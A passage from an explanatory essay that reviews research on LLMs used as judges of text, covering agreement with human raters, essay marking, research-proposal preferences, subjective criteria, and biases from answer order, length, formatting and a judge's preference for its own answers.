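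That was on a fairly easy mix of pairs, however. Agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% for chatbots of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, whose answers almost anyone can tell apart. A developer choosing between two versions of the same chatbot should expect agreement closer to 70%. The questions also mixed maths and coding problems, whose answers can be plainly wrong, with more subjective tasks such as writing a travel blog post.

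When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's verdict. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some of those willing to change had probably missed a mistake, and others may have been persuaded by a fluent explanation. But in at least 41% of these disagreements, the person thought GPT-4's verdict was reasonable and still kept their own. These cases look a lot like subjective disagreement, even though the benchmark includes maths.

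### Work with pass-or-fail criteria

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SkillForgeBench*, used an LLM judge on work that is much easier to check. Their benchmark tests AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with many steps, such as finding and fixing the errors in a bibliography. Each task has a list of pass-or-fail criteria. Some concern the finished files, and others concern how the agent worked, such as whether it verified a result afterwards. A model drafted the criteria, then two experts split compound ones, removed superficial ones and rewrote vague ones. The judge, GPT-5.5, could inspect the files and the record of the agent's actions.

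The researchers ran this judge twice on 50 tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 had attempted and compared its verdicts with human verdicts on 941 decisions. The first run disagreed with the human verdict on 34 decisions and the second on 32. The two runs disagreed with each other on 31, so the judge disagreed with humans about as rarely as it disagreed with itself. It agreed with the human verdicts about 96% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90. GPT-4's 85% agreement in the older study corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70, assuming 50% chance agreement.

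The experts had already done much of the difficult judging by then, when they chose the criteria and removed the vague ones. A newspaper could get similar agreement on whether a letter contains a proposal and still not know whether the letter is persuasive. The paper also gives no agreement rate between two people on these decisions, so we don't know whether a second person would have matched the first more or less often than the judge did.

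Small disagreements add up when a task passes only if it meets every criterion. If a judge has a 3.6% chance of differing from a person on each criterion, independently, it will differ on at least one of eight criteria about 25% of the time (1 − 0.964⁸). Many of these differences won't change whether the task passes, because it would have failed anyway, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the total number of passes. Still, on the criteria about how the agent worked, people passed 10 of the 50 tasks, while the judge passed 13 in one run and 10 in the other.

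### Essay marks

Studies of essay marking usually report quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for marks on a scale. Ordinary kappa treats every wrong mark alike, so a judge that gives 4 is equally wrong if the teacher gave 5 or 1. Quadratic weighted kappa counts each miss by the square of its size:

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap on the same essay) / (average squared gap when pairing the marks at random).

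Suppose a teacher gives four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 3, 3, 4 and 4. The squared gaps are 1, 0, 0 and 1, an average of 0.5. Pairing each of the teacher's marks with each of the judge's gives an average squared gap of 1.5, so the kappa is 1 − 0.5/1.5, or 0.67. Suppose another judge gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. Every mark is one point too low, but the kappa is higher, at 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71. This measure gives a lot of credit for putting essays in the right order.

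Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had five open-weight models mark nearly 40,000 essays from three collections. Llama 3.1 70B did best. On 24,728 persuasive essays by American school pupils, its overall marks had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.60 with the human marks. Its average mark was 0.05 points below the human average on a six-point scale, but it matched the human mark exactly on 47% of the essays. A school that compared the averages alone would not see how often the individual marks differed.

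On 6,482 essays by people learning English, the same model agreed with human markers more on cohesion (a kappa of 0.57) than on grammar (0.20), even though grammar has clearer rules. Its grammar marks averaged 1.04 points below theirs on a five-point scale. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the model concentrated on formal correctness, while human markers forgave errors as long as the meaning was clear. The model also didn't know the writers' ages or levels of English, so it may have applied the standard it would use for a native speaker.

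Much of the disagreement about grammar was therefore about strictness. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that adding about a point to every grammar mark would raise the kappa from 0.20 to about 0.49. A teacher could notice the problem from a few marked essays, since five were usually enough to detect a consistent bias in this collection, but would need more to measure it precisely.

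The same correction barely improves agreement on content. On a third collection of essays, also by learners of English, the model's marks for content averaged only 0.18 points too high, but the kappa was 0.39. Removing the difference in averages would raise it to about 0.40. The model and the human markers disagreed about which essays were better, and a fixed adjustment can't correct that. So content, the more subjective criterion, does seem harder to mark after correcting for strictness, although the comparison is between different essays and different markers.

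A full written rubric raised the best model's kappa for overall marks from 0.53 to 0.60. But when the model marked six qualities at once, its average kappa was 0.24 with the full rubric, down from 0.32 with a prompt that only named the qualities. The researchers think the long descriptions interfered with one another. A designer therefore can't assume that a more detailed rubric will bring a judge's marks closer to people's.

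It isn't clear that closer agreement with human marks is always better. For the American essays, the correlation with word count was 0.71 for human marks and 0.47 for the model's. As with the lawyers who preferred longer documents, the agreement figures can't show whether the extra length deserved credit.

The study also compares each model with a single human reference mark per essay, so it can't separate the model's mistakes from the kind of differences that would arise between two teachers. It left out proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude, and Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so newer judges may well do better. Size alone didn't help much, though, as the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored slightly below the 70-billion one.

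### Finding the rare bad text

An average agreement rate can be especially misleading when bad texts are rare. Suppose a company's chatbot writes 1,000 replies and 50 of them are poor. One judge flags 30 of the poor replies and 30 good ones, so it misses 20 poor replies and half of its warnings are false alarms. It still agrees with a careful human reader on 950 replies, or 95%. A second judge that approves everything also agrees on 95%, but it finds none of the poor replies.

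Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, tested how well a panel of LLM judges could find poor-quality texts among longer pieces written by language models. The task was difficult for both the LLM judges and crowdworkers, though the LLM judges did better overall. Panels of cheaper models matched developers' careful judgements less well than panels of the strongest models did. Earlier research on short factual questions had not found this disadvantage, so a judge that is good enough for checking short factual answers may be too weak for spotting a poor essay.

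This result also makes it harder to choose which people to compare LLM judges with. If LLM judges are better than crowdworkers at finding poor texts, studies that use crowdworkers' verdicts as the standard will count some of the LLMs' correct verdicts as mistakes. Developers are a stricter standard, but their time is limited, and they may care about faults that ordinary users wouldn't notice.

### Predicting what experts think of research proposals

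Research proposals are close to the subjective end of the range, because experts have to guess which projects will turn out to matter. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether LLMs could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field read 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in answer to 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

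Before discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, the figure was 49%. But it was 68% for preferences that researchers were strongly confident in by then, though this comes from only 65 comparisons. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

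Baig and colleagues therefore built their benchmark from the clearest cases. They kept a pair only if a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They also let each proposal appear in at most ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the original 166. This left 92 pairs. To estimate human accuracy, they compared each researcher's preference with scores from others who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher. The scores agreed with the preference 77% of the time. The rate was 83% when they used only pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were just 50 of those.

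Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, choosing the preferred proposal 60% of the time. None of the others was clearly distinguishable from chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The top score could be luck, since the best of 19 models guessing at random would typically also get about 60%.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's result wasn't just luck. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately. But these tests used the same 92 pairs, so luck in one would partly carry over to the other. It is safer to conclude that most models were far worse than the researchers at this task, and that Fable 5 may have been somewhat better than the rest.

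Part of the problem seems fixable. People and models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often did so when both proposals answered the same question. Judging by their explanations, they based 42% of their predictions for such pairs on this, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, though this is a very small sample.

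Giving the models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest this was because they often looked for simple patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, instead of working out what made a proposal good.

Being strong at other tasks doesn't seem to automatically make a model a good judge of text. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance as judges, although both were among the strongest models at working as agents.

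A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, while Fable 5 produced little text and apparently couldn't search the web. Another reader asked about letting the models debate, as the researchers had. Both points are fair reasons not to treat 77% and 60% as the limits of what people and models can do. The researchers might change many of their preferences if they studied each proposal carefully for a week.

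A larger problem is that the researchers could be wrong about which proposals are better. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoided this by measuring research judgement through results. A model planned a series of experiments on a fixed research problem, and a separate program wrote the code and reported the results. The score depended on how much computing the model needed to reach a given result. Across eight tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

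This is compatible with *TASTE*, because Sherburn's models saw the results of their experiments and didn't have to decide which problem was worth studying. But Sherburn's result is a reason not to treat low agreement with experts as proof of poor research judgement in general. Sherburn didn't need expert opinion because the experiments had measurable outcomes. An editor judging a persuasive letter has no such measure, except perhaps whether the letter changes readers' minds.

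### Ranking systems and judging single texts

A judge can be wrong about most individual texts and still rank the systems that wrote them correctly. Suppose two programs, A and B, each write four letters to the newspaper. An editor and an LLM judge score them out of 10:

| Letter about | A, editor | A, judge | B, editor | B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library hours | 9 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Parking | 5 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
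| Buses | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Playgrounds | 6 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| **Mean** | **7** | **7** | **5** | **5** |

The judge's scores and the editor's both average 7 for A and 5 for B. But the judge's score for every letter differs from the editor's by three points, and the judge ranks the editor's two favourites from each program last. If the newspaper printed every letter that scored 6 or more, the judge would make the wrong decision about six of the eight.

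Ranking is enough for choosing between two chatbots, publishing a table of models or checking whether a new version is better than the old one. It isn't enough for marking a pupil's essay, rejecting a research paper, awarding a prize or stopping a bad reply before a customer sees it, because these uses depend on individual verdicts, which can be wrong even when the average is right.

The errors in the table cancel out neatly because I made them do so.

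## Tests on texts that people disagree about

When readers disagree about a text, LLM judges can agree with one another about as much as people agree with one another, yet agree much less with people. This gap is small when raters can check the answer and larger for qualities such as how natural the language sounds. It arises partly because the same features affect both judges' and people's ratings, but by different amounts. Some researchers still report that LLM judges perform at or above human level on subjective tasks, mostly because they measure something else.

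### What separate answers make it possible to measure

When researchers ask several people to rate every text and keep all their answers, they can compare how well people agree with each other, how well judges agree with each other, and how well a judge agrees with a person. Kucia and colleagues instead used a single mark per essay. With only one agreed label per text, researchers can compare the judge only with that label, and they can't see how many people disagreed with it.

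Some tasks may have no single label that annotators should agree on. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), people and LLMs marked evaluative language, the wording that expresses a writer's attitude. Agreement was too low for either set of labels to be reliable training data, and the paper suggests that future work on subjective tasks consider preserving annotators' different perspectives. But some of the disagreement may have been error, because the texts were in English and none of the human annotators was a native speaker.

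### Five judges and three people

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, used 1,182 chatbot answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLMs rated every answer on three criteria. Task quality was whether the answer did what the question required, which raters could check. Linguistic acceptability was whether it would sound grammatical and natural to a native speaker. The last criterion was whether the answer contained hallucinations, meaning unsupported content. These are the average correlations between pairs of raters:

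| Criterion | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |

The texts and raters are the same in every row, so the drop from 88% to 58% must have something to do with the criteria.

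Mukherjee and colleagues call linguistic acceptability and hallucinations subjective, but this is debatable for hallucinations, because whether a claim has support is mostly a factual question. People may have disagreed because some missed errors, not because their standards differed. The researchers accept that noisy labels could explain part of the pattern, and they had only one checkable criterion to compare with the other two. The safest conclusion is that LLM judges fell furthest short where people also agreed less.

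Researchers can easily make judges look too good by accident if they compare them with an average of several people's ratings. Averaging three people's ratings partly cancels out their individual quirks, so the average is easier to match than any one person's ratings. On task quality, the judges correlated at 0.519 with the three-person average, while two people correlated at 0.474 with each other. A careless reader could conclude that the judges had beaten the human raters, but the judges correlated at only 0.418 with one person at a time.

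Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also held out one person, averaged the other two, and compared both the held-out person and the judges with that average. They report each correlation as the angle whose cosine equals it, so 0° is a perfect match and 90° is no relationship. On task quality, the typical judge was 60.7° from the average and the held-out person was 56.4° from it. The best judge was slightly closer than the person. On linguistic acceptability, the typical judge was at 75.4° and the person at 64.4°, and even the best judge did worse than the person. Averaging all five judges narrowed the gap on the two less checkable criteria but didn't close it.

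The size of the problem also varies by language. The correlation between two LLM judges exceeded the correlation between a judge and a person by 0.227 in Bengali but by only 0.005 in Telugu, though some languages had few answers.

The same paper includes a case where merging raters' labels made a result hard to interpret. LLM judges compared 2,430 pairs of answers to medical questions, and the average kappa was 0.445 between two judges but only 0.128 between a judge and the human labels. The dataset merged the labels of 15 people without recording who gave which, so nobody can calculate how well two of those people agreed. If their kappa was 0.15, the judges did nearly as well as a person, but if it was 0.5, the judges did badly.

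### Why judges can agree with each other but not with people

LLM judges can agree with each other because they share a standard that people don't. If two LLM judges favour polished letters and two newspaper editors favour letters that show local knowledge, adding ten more LLM judges with the same preference for polish would make the consensus look stronger without bringing it closer to the editors' view.

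A simple model gives a rough idea of how much of this happened with the Indian-language answers. Suppose a rater's scores vary for three independent reasons: qualities that everyone responds to, qualities that only the rater's own group (people or LLMs) responds to, and individual quirks. The correlation between a judge and a person is then the share of the variation that comes from qualities everyone responds to. The correlation between two judges is that share plus the share that only judges have in common. For linguistic acceptability, this gives:

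- shared by everyone: 0.207
- shared only by judges: 0.356 − 0.207 = 0.149
- shared only by people: 0.357 − 0.207 = 0.150

By this calculation, about 40% of what the judges had in common was something they didn't share with people. For task quality, the figure is about 20%. The real causes are surely less tidy, but the model shows why we can't tell from a high correlation between judges whether they agree with people. All or none of a 0.356 correlation between judges could come from something they share with people.

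One question in the study came from someone who wanted to know how to complain about their local health centre demanding money to see patients. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, the LLM judges emphasised detailed instructions for filing a complaint, while people also required the answer to address the patient's possible fear of retaliation from a clinic they depended on. On a question about which documents are needed to open a bank account, all five LLM judges and all three people gave full marks. These examples were hand-picked by the researchers, so they illustrate the gap but don't show what usually causes it.

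Overlapping training data could explain why different companies' models have similar preferences. The study doesn't show whether the judges failed to detect what people cared about, or detected it and gave it less weight.

### Do judges see the same features and weigh them differently?

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what a judge notices in a text from how much weight the judge gives it. They asked 21 LLMs to pick the better response in each of 50,013 pairs. They separately asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, including specificity, warmth and factual accuracy. Seven people then judged 23 of the pairs overall and on two or three attributes each.

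In one pair, someone wants to use up some bananas without making banana bread. One reply lists muffins, cookies, pancakes and smoothies. The other describes a frozen banana treat that the writer's mother used to make. All seven people said the list had more breadth and the other reply was better storytelling, as did every LLM whose answers on these attributes were consistent. But three people preferred the list, two preferred the story and two didn't choose, and the LLMs split 10 to 11.

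Across the 23 pairs, the human majority and the LLM majority agreed on 54 of 55 attribute comparisons, and people were tied on the other one. They agreed on only 13 of the 22 overall preferences that had a human majority. This suggests that people and LLMs detect the same features but weigh them differently.

Cao and colleagues model the weighing with a formula:

P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)).

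Each d is 1 if the judge consistently finds more of an attribute in A, −1 if it consistently finds more in B, and 0 if it doesn't consistently pick either. Each w is that attribute's weight, and b is the judge's general lean towards A. If A is the list of banana recipes and b is 0, a judge that gives breadth a weight of 2 and storytelling a weight of 1 has a 73% chance of preferring the list. Swapping the two weights lowers the chance to 27%, even though the d values stay the same.

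But the way Cao and colleagues chose the pairs exaggerates the contrast between 54 of 55 and 13 of 22. They picked 21 of the 23 pairs because the LLMs disagreed about the winner. When LLMs split 10 to 11, changing one vote reverses their majority, so that majority was unlikely to match the human majority much more often than a coin toss would. They also chose pairs whose differences were easy to inspect, which probably raised agreement on the attributes.

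The larger dataset has similar problems. Two LLMs that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, but this figure includes only the comparisons where each judge gave the same answer after the researchers swapped the order of the responses, about 22% of those possible. The overall preferences didn't have to pass this test. When the researchers used a single order for both, judges agreed about equally often on attributes (76.5%) and overall preferences (76.7%).

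The average also hides the results for the attributes that matter most. Judges that chose different winners agreed 91.5% of the time about which response was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time about which was more factually accurate and 66.0% about which had the more correct final answer. Two judges guessing at random would agree half the time. So judges that disagree about the winner often disagree about which answer is right, which isn't a matter of taste.

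There is better evidence that weights matter too. Cao and colleagues found that when two judges both had consistent views on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them, the judges still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. Each judge's estimated weights were stable when the researchers split the data in half, but they differed between judges. For example, Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness, while Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions above correctness.

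Even these results don't fully separate what judges see from how they weigh it, because the attribute answers record which response has more of an attribute but not how much more. Two judges may agree that one letter is more specific than another, though one judge sees a slight difference and the other a large one. In this analysis, that disagreement would look like a difference in weights. The researchers asked the judges how large the differences were but didn't analyse the answers.

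They also replaced either the weights or the attribute answers in a judge's formula with another judge's, and tested how well it predicted the first judge's choices. The formula predicted 82.2% of choices with the judge's own attribute answers and weights, 79.9% with another judge's weights, and 73.9% with another judge's attribute answers. The two replacements aren't equally large changes, so this doesn't show that differences in attribute answers matter more than differences in weights. But it would be surprising if judges saw the same attributes in a text and differed only in how they weighted them.

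Changing the weights still helps. When Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to each dataset's preferred answers, which came from people, other AI models or benchmarks, average accuracy on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Without one dataset, in which the preferred response was consistently the plainer one, the average gain falls from 5.5 to 4.0 percentage points. A newspaper could use this method to bring a judge's priorities closer to its editor's without retraining the model. But the judge would still get many pairs wrong, perhaps because it misread the letters or because the editor's priorities vary from letter to letter.

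### When several answers are reasonable

Keeping every rater's answer doesn't help much if the question keeps raters from saying all of what they think. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes forced choice, in which a rater must pick one option, from response sets, in which a rater picks every option that seems reasonable. When a rater finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable, forced choice records only one of them.

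Suppose the newspaper asks 100 readers whether a letter is persuasive and makes them choose "yes" or "no". Forty think only "yes" is reasonable, 20 think only "no" is, and 40 think either is. If those last 40 all choose "yes", the result is 80 to 20 in favour. If they all choose "no", it is 60 to 40 against. An LLM judge that answers "yes" then agrees with either 80% or 40% of the readers, although 80 of them consider its answer reasonable in both cases. A 60/40 split like the one in the earlier example could likewise come from readers who each accept only one answer or from readers who would have accepted either.

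Some LLM judges must pick a winner, and even those that may declare a tie don't necessarily do so when people are divided. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions with two defensible answers, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. Where they had data on how people answered, they generally kept only questions on which no more than 70% of people gave the same answer. Five LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered the questions themselves and also judged pairs of short arguments, one for each side. The models could stay neutral in both roles. They were fairly neutral when answering but took a side much more often when judging.

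This isn't necessarily a mistake, because an editor can have no view on how many friends people should have and still think that one letter about it is better argued. Radharapu and colleagues found that the judges responded to the quality of the reasoning and presentation, and that they became extremely neutral when the arguments were very brief. A judge that scored the two arguments separately also counted as neutral only if it gave both the same score out of 10, and the scores could easily differ by chance. The human data recorded how people answered the questions, not which of these arguments they found better, so we can't tell from it whether people would have called more ties.

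The result matters more for training, because a chatbot rewarded by such a judge could learn to take sides on questions it would otherwise leave open.

### Do judges reach the human ceiling?

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, are much more optimistic about LLM judges. They argue that people agree too little on subjective qualities to provide a stable standard, and that well-prompted judges match or exceed human agreement. They tested this on emotional support, where a good chatbot has to know when not to give advice. They put the correlation between human raters at about 0.45 and report 0.84 for a panel of five LLM judges from different model families.

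The 0.84 measures only how consistent the judges are with one another. It is compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that judges could be consistent about something that people cared about less. When Huang and colleagues compared their judges' scores with human ratings of real support conversations, the correlation was only about 0.40. Kendall's tau, which handles tied scores better, was 0.15.

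Those human ratings were a poor test because the people giving the support rated themselves, on a five-point scale. The low figures therefore don't show that the judges were bad, but they don't support the claim that judges match people either. The researchers acknowledge that their consistency checks are no replacement for asking people to apply the same rubric.

Comparing 0.84 with 0.45 is also unfair to people, because it sets a panel of five judges against individual human raters. If two raters correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the average of k such raters as

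kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For five people who correlate at 0.45, this gives 2.25 / 2.8, or about 0.80. Most of the LLM judges' apparent advantage would disappear in a comparison with a panel of five people.

Consistency is still valuable for some purposes. The judges' score for holding back advice fell by 2.44 points on a 10-point scale between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, while the average over nine criteria fell by only 0.32. Telling GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem raised its score for holding back advice by 3.46. The judges had evidently detected a real change in behaviour that barely showed in the average. Their consistency doesn't establish whether people in distress would have preferred less advice.

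Other studies compare judges with people more directly, and some find that the judges are close to human level. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people each decided whether 30 chatbot responses broke a written rule. Kappa was 0.76 between two people and 0.71 between a person and the LLM judge. A written rule about one kind of violation leaves less room for different priorities than a request to rate how natural an answer sounds, so this result is consistent with those on linguistic acceptability.

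Human-level agreement can also mean that the task is hard for both humans and the LLM judge. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. On one of the hardest labels, kappa was 0.54 between two experts and 0.52 between an expert and the LLM judge. The judge agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert did, but a researcher who needed dependable labels couldn't have relied on either alone.

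A judge can agree with a person more closely than another person does, so calling human agreement a "ceiling" is misleading. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.45, a judge that perfectly predicted the average opinion of a large group of similar people would correlate with one of them at √0.45, or about 0.67. A judge at 0.45 has matched a typical person but could still improve a lot. For linguistic acceptability in the Indian languages, two people correlated at 0.357, which gives a maximum of about 0.60 by the same calculation. The judges reached 0.207.

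## Experiments that change what should not matter

An LLM judge's verdict can depend on which text comes first, how a text is laid out, which model wrote it, and what experts supposedly thought of it. The order of two texts now makes little difference to the best models. Formatting still sways many judges, and most models tested rate their own answers higher than other models rate them. Essay marks can also change a lot when a school switches models or moves to a newer version of the same model.

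Agreement rates couldn't show whether the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* were rewarding length or quality. An experiment can separate the two by holding quality fixed and changing one other thing. Suppose the newspaper's judge compares the letter about heating with the letter about the heart twice, in opposite orders, and picks whichever comes first each time. The letters are the same both times, so their quality can't explain the change. Nobody has to know which letter is better, so the method works even when readers disagree.

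A judge may give different verdicts on two identical runs, so an experimenter has to check how many verdicts would have changed with the same input. What shouldn't matter isn't always obvious. The order of the texts clearly shouldn't, but bullet points might make a text easier to read, and extra length might make it more complete. In those cases it helps to know how people respond to the same change.

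### The order of two texts

The standard test for order effects is the one that Zheng and colleagues ran on GPT-4, in which the judge compares each pair in both orders. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) uses the term "position flip" for a case where the judge picks a different text after the swap. Suppose the newspaper tests its judge on 100 pairs of letters and doesn't allow ties:

| Result over the two orders | Pairs |
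|---|---|
| The same letter wins both times | 80 |
| Whichever letter comes first wins | 15 |
| Whichever letter comes second wins | 5 |

The judge flips on 20 pairs, so its flip rate is 20%. It also leans towards the first position, since the first letter wins 80 + 30 = 110 of the 200 verdicts, or 55%. If the 20 flips had split evenly, the first letter would have won half the verdicts. A designer who checked only for a lean would then have concluded that order didn't matter, although it changed the verdict on a fifth of the pairs.

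*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured flip rates for 17 judges on pairs of answers from MT-Bench. The average was 9.9%, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3.5% and GPT-5.4 at 11.4%. On JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with checkable answers, the average rose to 17.3%. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, flipped on 38% of those pairs, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on only about 2%. The researchers had switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the rates might differ in normal use.

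Older and smaller models can be much worse. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models from 2024, which reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Random choice would reverse half. The models picked the first answer 77.8% of the time, so nearly all of the reversals must have favoured whichever answer came first.

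Other judges lean the opposite way. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs of summaries. It picked whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first for one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only a slight lean. The effect can also depend on which quality is being judged. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test in several languages, judges leaned towards the first answer about three times as strongly when they judged relevance as when they judged naturalness.

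Nobody has established why order matters. LLMs process text in sequence, so a judge has already read the first letter when it reaches the second. This could explain why the two positions aren't equivalent, but not why different models favor different positions. Many judges flipped more often on the harder questions, which suggests that order matters most when the judge can't tell which text is better.

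The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and treat a flip as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did. This doubles the cost and doesn't make the judge any better at telling texts apart. Suppose readers agree with the newspaper's judge on 72 of the 80 stable pairs. On each of the other 20 pairs, the judge picks the readers' favourite in exactly one of the two orders, so a single comparison in random order gets about 10 of them right. Judging each pair once therefore gets about 82 pairs right and 18 wrong, while treating flips as ties gets 72 right and 8 wrong and leaves 20 undecided. That is an improvement only if naming the wrong winner is worse than naming none.

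*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports mixed results from this remedy with five judges. On MT-Bench, where some of the human verdicts are ties, it raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, though only the largest gain was clearly more than chance. LLMBar consists of deliberately misleading pairs in which one answer is always better, so a tie is always wrong, and there the remedy lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points. A better prompt sometimes helped more. When Claude Sonnet 4 also had to apply a rubric and reason step by step, its verdicts flipped less often, so the share of ties on MT-Bench fell from 32.8% to 12.5%. Its agreement with people rose from 58.8% to 69.5%.

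### Length

The effect of length is harder to test, because a longer text usually says more. Soumik used two kinds of pairs to separate length from content. In 50 pairs, a model had expanded one answer to nearly three times its length without adding new facts. In another 25, one answer was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text. A judge that responds only to content should rate the padded answer the same as the original, but rate the complete answer above the truncated one.

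When one answer had text missing, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. They differed a lot on padding. Soumik scored this as the share of pairs where the judge picked the longer answer minus the share where it picked the shorter one. The score was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred the shorter answers.

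Norman and colleagues seem to contradict this. For all 21 judges in that part of their study, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, and they suggest that length bias has shrunk considerably since 2023. But Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini models were in both studies, so the disagreement must come from differences between the tests, not from newer models. Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in quality as well as length, so a correlation near zero doesn't show what happens when someone pads a text.

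How much the answers differ in length probably matters too. In *PRIMEAPE*, the judges' extra preference for longer answers was −0.2 points when the lengths differed by less than a quarter, but 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from earlier research, in which long medical answers kept their high scores even after the experimenters attached them to unrelated questions.

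Judges may have learned this preference from people, since developers train models partly on human verdicts and people also often favour longer texts. One remedy is to estimate from many verdicts how much length affects them and subtract that effect. This works for padding, but it also removes credit for length that adds useful content, as in the pairs with missing text. None of the prompts Soumik tried reduced the preference for padding in every model. A strict word limit would probably help the newspaper more than adjusting the verdicts or changing the prompt.

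### Formatting

Soumik found that formatting affected most of the judges more than order or length did. Each pair presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and bullet points. On the same kind of scale, where 0 means no preference, the score in favour of markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. If there were no ties, a score of +0.76 would mean the judge chose the markdown version 88% of the time.

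Some of this preference for markdown might be reasonable, because people like clear formatting too. The dietitians and maths teachers in Szymanski and colleagues' study began asking for it once they saw it. But when two people compared 30 of Soumik's pairs, they chose markdown only 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, while GPT-4o was close to the human rate. The gap is large for most of the judges, but two people are too few to settle how much formatting readers want.

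Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference without removing it. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 0.68 to 0.49, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Stripping the formatting from every text before judging would be more thorough. That makes sense for letters to a newspaper, but not for recipes or instructions, where layout is part of the quality. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models need to be tested separately.

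### A judge's own text

Developers often have a model judge its own answers alongside a competitor's. If the model prefers its own, it may be biased, or its answers may be better. Ansari and colleagues separated the two by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Each model ranked all eight answers to each question with the models' names hidden. If a model ranks its own answer second and the other seven models rank that answer fourth on average, the bias is two places.

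On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 places better than the other models ranked them. All eight models showed this bias, including some whose answers ranked among the weakest. Because eight ranks always average 4.5, this means a model typically ranked its own answer at about 3.4, while the others ranked it at about 4.7. The bias persisted when the judges had no rubric. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places, so the bias wasn't just due to models seeing their own names. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

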